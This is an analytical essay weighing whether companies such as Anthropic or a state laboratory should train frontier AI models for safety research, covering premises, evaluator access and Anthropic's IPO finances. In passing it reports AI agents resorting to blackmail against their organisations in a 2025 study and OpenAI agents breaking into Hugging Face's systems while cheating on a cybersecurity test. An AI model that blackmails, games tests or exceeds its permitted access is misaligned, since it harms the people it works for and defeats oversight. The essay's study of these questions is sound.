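# Should a company or a state train frontier AI models for the sake of safety? Their incentives compared

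## The argument and the two kinds of organisation that make it

The frontier-models argument is the claim that an organisation which cares about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) should train the most capable AI models itself, because important safety research requires them. Its best-known proponent is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and some writers have made much the same case for a government laboratory. An organisation that follows the argument builds the most advanced examples of a technology it thinks may be dangerous. The argument's strength depends partly on facts about AI research, which are the same for everyone, and partly on whether the organisation making it would behave as it promises.

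### Frontier models and safety research

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. It loses that status once newer models are much more capable.

A language model such as Claude is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set through training rather than by hand. The weights start at random values. Developers have the model predict the next fragment of a passage, measure the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A training run repeats this over trillions of fragments on thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, using a shorter round of training on examples and ratings to teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

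Whoever holds the weights can run the model, study it and alter it. Most customers don't have the weights and instead send text to the developer's computers through a paid interface (an API) and get text back. Inside access means access to the weights and the training process, and much of the argument depends on how much more a researcher can do with it than with the paid interface.

Training frontier models is very expensive, whether a company or a state does it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the people who later founded the company worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which let developers predict how much a model will improve when they enlarge it and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, a model with more than 173 billion weights. If capability follows from size, data and computation, an organisation can stay at the frontier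 only by spending more and more. A company has to raise that money from investors and customers, and a state has to raise it from taxpayers.

Safety researchers study how to train a model to behave as its developers intend, and how to tell whether it will, including in situations they never tested. To explain why this is difficult, Anthropic compares people supervising a system more able than themselves to a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Those working on scalable oversight look for ways to use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Others trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, or test models for deception and power-seeking.

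Some of this work also makes models easier to sell. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Anthropic thinks this was safety research but acknowledges a long-running debate over whether it "really" was. Outsiders therefore cannot always tell which of a laboratory's projects it would have pursued for money alone.

### The company version

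The argument in its present form goes back to *Core views*, which Anthropic published in March 2023. The text begins with a general view of science: researchers rarely make quick progress without close contact with the thing they study. That view does not by itself call for frontier models, as the company concedes, because one could imagine doing the experiments on small ones. Anthropic's reply is that large models differ in kind from small ones, with some changes arriving suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. It then gives four more specific reasons:

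- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level, and researchers without such systems can make little headway on them.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers by a written set of principles. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. A small model does these things too badly for anyone to learn whether the method is sound.
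- The models that worry the company are future ones, so researchers need to see how safety methods and model properties change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expects such evidence to come only from work on large models.

Some of these reasons are easier to test than others. An experiment can settle whether Constitutional AI fails on a small model, but the claim that the worst dangers appear only near human level was a forecast in 2023, and the company worded it as one. The argument about scale requires models of a range of sizes, including a large one, but it does not require the best model in the world.

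Anthropic argues in a footnote that it has to build large models to study them. It writes that using models through an API is not enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require it to develop AI systems internally. Strictly speaking, this work requires only access to a model's internals. Building a model is one way to get that access, but a contract or law that opened another developer's model to researchers could also provide it, at least in principle.

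Anthropic also admits a trade-off. Its safety research may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, because the company has to build more capable models in order to study them. But if the most safety-conscious researchers hold back too far, they will only work on systems well behind the frontier, which will slow research the company considers vital. To manage this trade-off, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its research on raising capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but put safety research ahead of public release, and began deploying the model once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

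The company set all these restraints itself and could loosen them. The argument therefore also needs the trust premise, which is that the organisation will put safety first even when that means giving up money, power or speed. A safety-focused company, meaning one that gives safety as a main reason for building frontier models, asks the public to accept this premise along with the four research reasons.

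By 2026 Anthropic's argument relied more on the "built anyway" premise, which holds that others will build the same models if this organisation does not. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if others will build powerful AI in any case, it is better that some of the leading developers care about safety. The document refers readers back to *Core views*, so the research reasons still support the bet. It also describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. In 2023 the company had written about release mainly as something to be careful with, but by 2026 selling Claude was an explicit part of its case.

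Anthropic made the argument to potential investors in its prospectus in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* summarised the case as the idea that Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

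### The state version

Two months after *Core views*, Samuel Hammond argued for a government programme in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The post, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expanded on his essay in *Politico*. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Hammond chose the comparison because that project set out to master a dangerous technology, and he wanted to distinguish his proposal from calls to pause research on more powerful models.

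He gave the project five functions. It would bring the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and prevent a race. It would build government-owned data centres with the highest security, including an "air gap" from outside networks. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities. It would give academics and other outside scientists testbeds for studying the inner workings of large models. Finally, it would give the government a platform for training models for its own needs, to protect sensitive data and hedge against corporate power.

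Hammond borrowed the idea of safety levels from biological laboratories to decide which work belonged inside the project. Companies could continue "green" work freely, which covered nearly all existing products. For "orange" work, such as models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest), they would disclose their plans, accept testing and outside audits, and keep the weights closed. "Red" work would include training runs so large that the law would permit them only in the government's secured data centres.

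Like Anthropic, Hammond thinks researchers learn about dangerous behaviour by experimenting on large models, which is one reason he wants the state to pay for such runs. He also argues that companies leave large areas unexplored because they train what they can sell, whereas a government could spend money on training runs "with no obvious commercial value". In interpretability, for example, developers may have to accept worse performance to get a model whose workings people can follow, and private firms are not racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such inefficient models. A government could also train models far more powerful than any company can yet afford, and so learn what they can do years before they reach the market. By the figures Hammond uses, training GPT-4 cost at most $200 million, while the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, about 120 times as much.

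Hammond also wants researchers to train some AI systems to be bad on purpose, so that they can see how failures develop, and he considers this too risky for a private body. In 2023 Anthropic proposed deliberately training harmful traits such as deception into small models, but ruled out doing so with models capable of serious harm. Hammond would have the state run roughly the experiments that Anthropic ruled out. He accepts that a very large training run might produce a superintelligence directly, and would rather find that out under controlled conditions. His confidence depends heavily on the air gap, which closes one escape route but does not limit what the government might do with the model.

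Hammond relies on the "built anyway" premise as openly as Anthropic does. He writes that human-level AI is coming "whether we like it or not", barring an implausible worldwide crackdown. Like Anthropic, he allows that the research might provide solid grounds for shutting the whole enterprise down. He has little faith in regulation because he expects the industries with most to lose from AI to capture it, so he would put his project outside the usual regulatory process. He says little about why a multi-billion-dollar programme under the same politicians would escape similar pressures.

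In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed another way to create public laboratories. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the United States should take over the two companies if they fail in the financial markets. The research side of each company would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, while local or regional bodies would run the computing side like a water or electricity utility. Schneier and Sanders also attack the trust premise as it applies to companies. They say founders of both companies claimed that they could be trusted where others could not, and that market incentives then captured them.

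Yet Schneier and Sanders base their case for the state on public benefit, not on the frontier-models argument. They want open and transparent models, no money from advertisers, properly licensed training data, and less waste from rival training runs. They mention safety mostly as the mission to which the companies' staff could return. They call the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that could stand in for people across most kinds of work) fanciful and anti-social, and they would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. A laboratory run this way might well fall behind the frontier, which Schneier and Sanders would not consider a failure, though for Hammond it would defeat much of the purpose.

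### What counts as a state lab

A state lab is a laboratory that a government owns or directs and pays for, and that trains its own models. Governments can take part in AI in several other ways, and commentators sometimes call all of them "nationalisation".

| Arrangement | What the government does | Who trains the models |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets rules and punishes breaches | Companies |
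| Government testing | Examines companies' models for dangers | Companies |
| Equity stake | Holds shares, with or without votes | Companies |
| Takeover | Acquires a company with its staff and weights | The acquired company, under public control |
| State lab | Owns or directs a laboratory and funds it | The laboratory itself |

The looser usage has some merit. Kalash (2026) points out in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that state control seldom begins with an outright seizure, which he thinks unlikely in most democracies. It begins with shares, subsidies, government contracts and vetoes on security grounds. He cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake, and that India's government may take a small holding in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. But Kalash wants such holdings to be passive, with capped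 or suspended votes and no power over what the models produce. A government with such a stake shares in the profits but gains no inside access, so the frontier-models argument does not support it. A takeover is different, because the acquired company becomes a state lab if it keeps training models.

Hammond's project fits more than one of these categories. His orange level amounts to regulation with testing. At the red level, companies would do their own work in government buildings under official supervision, and would also share a plan for creating the most powerful models. The project is fully a state lab only in the training runs that the government directs and pays for.

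Public laboratories already train models in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, according to Schneier and Sanders. The clearest example is Apertus, which the Swiss federal technical universities in Lausanne and Zurich published with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They trained its 70 billion weights from scratch on about 15 trillion fragments of text. This took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier, are around 2 × 10²⁵, so Apertus used perhaps a third as much computation. Computation is an imperfect guide to ability, since training methods improve.

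Singapore's national AI programme produces SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Recent versions start from weights published by companies such as Google and Alibaba, so their general ability depends largely on those companies' models, and they trail the frontier by about as much. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably closer to the frontier, but its Intern-S1 model of July 2025 also began from an Alibaba model, so it is hard to credit the laboratory with all of the result. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Chinese and open-source competitors are only a few months behind the leading American developers, but that estimate includes private companies.

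People can check the company version of the argument against what companies have done. No publicly known state lab trains models at the frontier, so people have to judge the state version by what is known about how governments behave in comparable work.

Anthropic and Hammond make nearly the same argument, in places almost word for word, but companies and governments face different pressures. A company faces investor pressure, which is the influence that people who supply capital and expect a return have on its decisions. A government may want a frontier model for prestige, or standing with other states and its own public, regardless of the model's practical use. Its security agencies (defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence services) have their own plans for such a model, and elections may replace the people who made the original promises. But a democratic government is also accountable,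 which means it has a duty to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

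## Which premises depend on who makes the argument

The frontier-models argument has five premises, and an organisation that relies on it needs all of them:

1. Important safety research requires frontier models.
2. The research also requires inside access, which an organisation can get only by training its own models.
3. The organisation can pay to stay at the frontier.
4. Others will build the same models if this organisation does not (the "built anyway" premise).
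5. The organisation will put safety first when money, power or speed pull the other way (the trust premise).

Only premise 1 is equally true for a company and a state. The other four concern a particular organisation's powers and conduct.

### Premise 1: safety research requires frontier models

In 2026 a researcher checked this premise against 521 papers and blog posts, dated 2019 to 2025, from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified each one by how far its main result depended on frontier models. It scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 and left the other 44 unscored for lack of evidence.

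| Score | Meaning | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no AI model at all, as with a mathematical proof | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result ("capability-assisted") | 32.9% |
| 4 | Only a frontier model could have shown the main result ("frontier-dependent") | 2.7% |

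Using a frontier model was not enough to score 4. One 2025 study tested whether AI agents would turn on the organisations they worked for. It included some of the best models of the day, but it scored 3 because DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, also resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. OpenAI's work on "deliberative alignment" scored 4 because its researchers trained o1, then a frontier model, to reason about written safety rules before answering, and did not show the effect in any weaker model.

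The premise looks stronger for influential work. Among the 96 papers in the top quarter for citations per year, 7.3% scored 4 and 47.9% scored 3. The frontier companies contributed to 52% of the most cited work, compared with 36% of all work of known origin. Anthropic could fairly claim this as support, though well-known companies with large research staffs would probably attract more citations anyway.

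Scores varied widely by subfield. In evaluations, where researchers measure what models can do and how they misbehave, 62.5% of the work scored 3. Control research, which studies how to supervise a model that may be working against its developers, had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%. A model too weak to subvert anything makes a poor test of that supervision. All 43 theoretical papers scored 1 or 2, and so did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability. Interpretability was one of Anthropic's reasons for developing models itself, yet most researchers who published in that field did their work with models below the frontier.

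These scores are rough. The researcher labelled only ten papers by hand. The language model's scores matched the researcher's on five and were one step off on the other five, usually too high. None of those disagreements involved a 4, and the researcher says agreement on that category hasn't been measured. In another check, on 100 papers, instructions that leaned towards the frontier-models argument raised the share of 4s from zero to 5%.

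A more serious problem is that the published record is incomplete. Companies do not publish all their safety work, and research that depends on frontier models is the most likely to go unpublished. Researchers elsewhere choose questions they can answer with the models they have, so a low count of 4s partly reflects who had access. Anthropic's most worrying claim, that some dangers might arise only near human level, concerns models that mostly did not exist in those years.

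On the other hand, a result that required the best model of 2024 may require only an ordinary one in 2026, so frontier access often lets researchers answer a question earlier than others could have. An early answer matters most when companies are already using the dangerous model. Some critics of *Core views* think researchers already have a long backlog of questions about existing models. These critics argue that if nobody can predict the next model's abilities, developers should stop enlarging models until they work out what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

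Frontier models help with a good deal of safety research and are necessary for a small part of it, mainly testing and controlling the most advanced systems. This premise is weaker than the one Anthropic started with, and a government's researchers would have to rely on the same weaker version.

### Premise 2: only training gives inside access

Anthropic was right that researchers need more access to models than a paid interface gives them. For a company, that need leads almost directly to training its own models, because the other frontier weights belong to rivals who have no reason to share their most valuable secret with a competitor. A state is not a competitor in the same sense, and by 2026 governments had obtained a fair amount of access without training any models.

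The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test companies' models before release. In late 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its staff can find out what a model can do in those areas, but testing alone does not give them the weights or a view of the training process.

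Some tests require the weights, and a government that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger CAISI with a sealed-off facility that could withstand attacks by other states. Without such a facility, according to the memo, the centre could not safely host a model's internals. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of 16,000, so a government could examine models from the inside with about 1 to 3 per cent of the chips used for that training run. The newest models may need more chips to run, but the gap is large enough to allow for that.

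President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* created another voluntary route in June 2026. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Commentary on the legal site Mondaq points out that the 30 days replaced a planned 90-day review, and that companies may find it risky to refuse. The order doesn't define "access", so it doesn't guarantee that the government will get the model's weights.

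Outsiders cannot learn much more about this route. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House completed the detailed framework by 3 August without disclosing the document or what it measures. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

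Tests just before release also come late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught this by testing the finished model, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Many also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

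In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside the company. Anthropic announced its first terms in October, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives further details, as do two of the evaluators in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

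| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models (some unreleased), training data and records of flagged behaviour | Six people for four months, with scoped access |
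| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Two defined assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models deceive or manipulate | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These arrangements give much more access than a paid interface does. According to ITPro, OpenAI's assessors can receive source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A few outsiders can therefore now study the internals of frontier models they didn't build.

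Evaluators still cannot do everything a developer can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Even with more access, evaluators would still be examining only the training runs a company has chosen to do. A researcher who wants to know how a model would have turned out with different data or rewards needs someone to pay for another run.

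A state can also require access by law. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists asks officials to study whether existing laws also cover access to models for safety tests, or whether Congress should pass a new one. A legislature could require companies to admit public researchers on terms at least as good as METR now has at Anthropic, whereas Anthropic cannot require this of OpenAI.

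Compelling a company has drawbacks, because it may hand over only what the law demands, and officials who have never trained a model may not know what to ask for. This is a reason for a government to train some models of its own, perhaps at the scale of Apertus, so that it has experienced staff, but a much weaker reason to train the largest models in the world. Premise 2 therefore supports frontier training by a company far more than by a state, which would need its own frontier runs mostly for experiments that it cannot persuade or compel a company to do.

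### Premise 3: the organisation can pay

In 2023 Anthropic observed that training a leading model still cost far less than "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope. Developers have since bought far more chips. The Federation of American Scientists memo mentions a cluster of 200,000 chips at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $6 billion. According to the memo, the US Department of Energy normally spends $400 million to $600 million to build a supercomputing facility. A frontier laboratory would therefore cost far more than ordinary public science projects, but a rich state could afford it, since $6 billion is a quarter of Hammond's figure for the Manhattan Project.

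Whoever funds a lab gains some influence over what it does. A company has to satisfy customers, who want useful products soon, and investors, who want growth. Hammond rightly points out that a state lab can work for years on models that nobody would buy, but it can do so only while a legislature keeps funding it. Trump's order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase meaning that agencies need money from Congress to carry it out. CAISI, whose funding the memo calls precarious, received about $10 million a year in mid-2025, while the British institute started with £100 million.

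Money may also fail to attract the staff. In a 2024 paper, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposed that the American government build its own AI, from data centres to applications, and expected "more affordable mission-driven staff" to help run it. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer in the AI infrastructure business who has also worked in government supercomputing, replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* that no such people exist in AI. He thinks governments will keep losing experts to industry until they offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. A bigger budget deals only with the first of these. Training new experts does not help much either, because industry can hire them too.

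Lockwood's critique is a personal blog post, and he says he is not an expert in AI or policy. The difficulty he describes is real, but it affects testing less than training. According to the memo, CAISI has done rigorous evaluations on a tiny budget, and even the enlarged centre would need only 80 to 150 technical staff. A state lab training frontier models would have to compete with the leading companies for the few people who have managed the largest training runs.

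Lockwood notes that the Department of Energy pays contractors to run its national laboratories, as UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge. These contractors can pay more than the civil service does, while the government still owns the laboratories and directs their work. But the contractors cannot offer shares that might multiply in value, which puts them at a disadvantage in hiring. The lack of shares may help with safety, because researchers who own shares lose money if their employer slows down.

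A government that took over a laboratory would gain its experienced staff but could not force them to stay. The Cairo Review describes this risk in China, where a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. American researchers could leave just as easily, and some of them already object to defence work.

Anthropic satisfies premise 3 for as long as customers and investors keep paying. A large state could find the money if its legislature agreed. It is doubtful that it could hire the people it would need, and no government has yet tried to do so at the frontier.

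### Premise 4: others would build the models anyway

A company can decline to build a frontier model, but it cannot stop its competitors from building one. It can ask legislators to act, and until they do, the "built anyway" premise describes its position fairly well. But the premise leaves out that a strong new company gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so the models they would have built anyway may arrive sooner.

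A state makes law for every company within its borders. It could require a licence for training runs above a certain size, as Hammond's "red" level would, or forbid them. Large runs are hard to hide because they take a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, which developers often rent from a few cloud companies. The state would need to revise a fixed limit on computing power regularly as developers learn to do more with less of it, but for some years at least the limit would cover most work at the frontier.

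In 2026 the American government showed that it could intervene after a model was trained, when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies seem to have improvised the decision, and it remains unclear who has the authority to make the next one. Restricting access to a finished model is also easier than restricting a training run, and a government would probably want a specific law before doing the latter.

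The same administration has declined to create one of the obvious tools, mandatory licences for developing or releasing new models. Nothing in the White House order authorises them. Whether or not that is good policy, if American officials say that American companies will build these models anyway, they are describing the result of a choice they could reverse. Chinese officials have even more influence over domestic companies, through security reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power.

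For a state, then, the premise holds only against foreign rivals, and its strength depends on which state is making the argument. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so an American ban would stop most frontier development and leave mainly Chinese companies as rivals. A Swiss ban would change almost nothing, so on this premise Switzerland is in much the same position as a company, and Britain nearly is too.

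Companies might respond to a ban by moving. Lockwood asks what would stop AI development from shifting to countries with lighter rules, since other places can also supply space, power, cooling and money. American controls on chip exports would slow such a move but not stop it forever. States can also negotiate with each other. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. No such agreement exists, so a government can still reasonably plan for foreign models it cannot stop.

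Premise 4 also makes premise 2 harder for a state to defend. If domestic companies are going to build frontier models anyway, the state can pass a law that lets public researchers inspect them. A company has no such power over its rivals' models, which will stay closed to it. The state therefore has a narrower case for its own laboratory. It might want one because foreign rivals are building models that it can neither forbid nor examine, or because no company will run some valuable experiments, such as those with Hammond's deliberately bad AI systems.

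### Premise 5: the organisation will put safety first

The first four premises could all be true of a laboratory that had no interest in safety. A company that wanted only profit, or a defence ministry that wanted only better weapons, could also have frontier models, inside access, plenty of money and determined rivals. Anthropic needs the trust premise to explain why the world is better off with its laboratory than with one more competitor, and a government needs it to explain why its laboratory would do more than add a state to the race.

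The premise matters most if the research results are bad. In *Core views*, Anthropic considered a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. Its role would then be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It would have to campaign against its own product, and its staff and investors would lose a great deal. Critics objected at the time that the company had said little about how it would raise the alarm and had made no binding commitment to do so. The head of a state lab would similarly have to tell ministers that their flagship project should end, perhaps while a rival state continued its own.

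Outsiders cannot observe such a decision in advance, so they have to judge an organisation by how it behaves when less is at stake. OpenAI's programme of embedded evaluators is a recent test for companies. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI announced something narrower two months later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because no one had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. California has also sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer those allegations in court.

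Anthropic's record on evaluators is better, though it too kept some control. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Reuters reports that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic made a real concession in the final terms, which give it no veto over METR's findings and let METR publicly dispute any redaction, even if that embarrasses the company.

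The companies also choose their examiners, and in some cases pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, for its work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outsiders have no uniform rules to rely on. Even honest evaluators with good access may miss things because, researchers told NPR, test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world.

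A state lab would have no share price to protect, but the American government's conduct as an examiner gives little reason to trust it more than a company. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the classified standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside it can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers for money.

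That proposal deals with a government that judges other people's models. With a state lab, the same government could build the models, examine them and be their main customer, with secrecy laws covering all three roles. METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic. An assessor inside a classified laboratory might be prosecuted for doing the same, unless a legislature had given assessors the right to inspect and report.

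## Profit and investor pressure

A company that trains frontier models has to pay for computing power before it has anything to sell. It raises the money from investors who expect a return, which it can deliver only if customers keep choosing its models over its rivals'. It has to release better models often to keep those customers, and each release takes time and chips that its researchers could have used for safety work. The share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 gives figures for much of this. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

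### From computing costs to new releases

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that by 2 November, when it amended the prospectus, the company had signed purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in that much, though it has up to two decades to pay. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements that fix no amount.

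Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, by the figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which is more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate ($67.8 billion). When its known commitments stood at $518 billion, about 80% of them came from contracts that it could not end, or had to pay for whether or not it used the capacity, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, which cited Reuters. One set of agreements, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

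Signing fewer contracts for computing power would not have removed the problem. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. A company can reserve chips early and have to find customers to cover the cost, or wait to see whether it needs them and pay more.

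Anthropic has enough cash to survive a pause of several months, and probably a longer one. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the flotation brought it roughly another $79 billion. Together those sums would cover the coming year's computing payments three times over. Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in detail, points out that the company still has most of the money it ever raised. During a pause, it could also use chips intended for training to serve existing customers or run safety experiments.

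The pressure comes more from what investors expect later. On the first day of trading, they valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion, or about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect the company to grow. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which drew on Reuters' reading of a draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models increase customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Anthropic also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases part of staying at the frontier.

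The third quarter illustrates how quickly customers respond. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, then rose by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to models that customers liked less, just as OpenAI released an impressive rival. Seasonal habits may also have contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* notes that many customers have no long-term contract and can leave when they like. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

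Some of Anthropic's investors have more than one reason to want it to grow. Amazon and Google each own shares worth more than $100 billion, sell Anthropic computing power, and resell its models through their cloud services, which brought in 47% of its revenue in 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the flotation. If Anthropic slowed down, most of these companies would lose sales as well as money on their shares. Even without using their shareholder votes, they could put pressure on Anthropic when negotiating its next computing contract.

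### What releases take from safety work

Anthropic published a rare measurement of its priorities in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out.

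Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it classified work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Some safety research also depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The frontier-models argument also implies a fairly low share, since training the model is supposed to be the expensive step that makes cheaper safety experiments possible. But Anthropic would train models to sell even if it did no safety research, so an outsider cannot tell from the 6% figure which purpose determines the budget. A series of such figures would be more useful, especially one that covered the weeks before a major release.

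The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. In it, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

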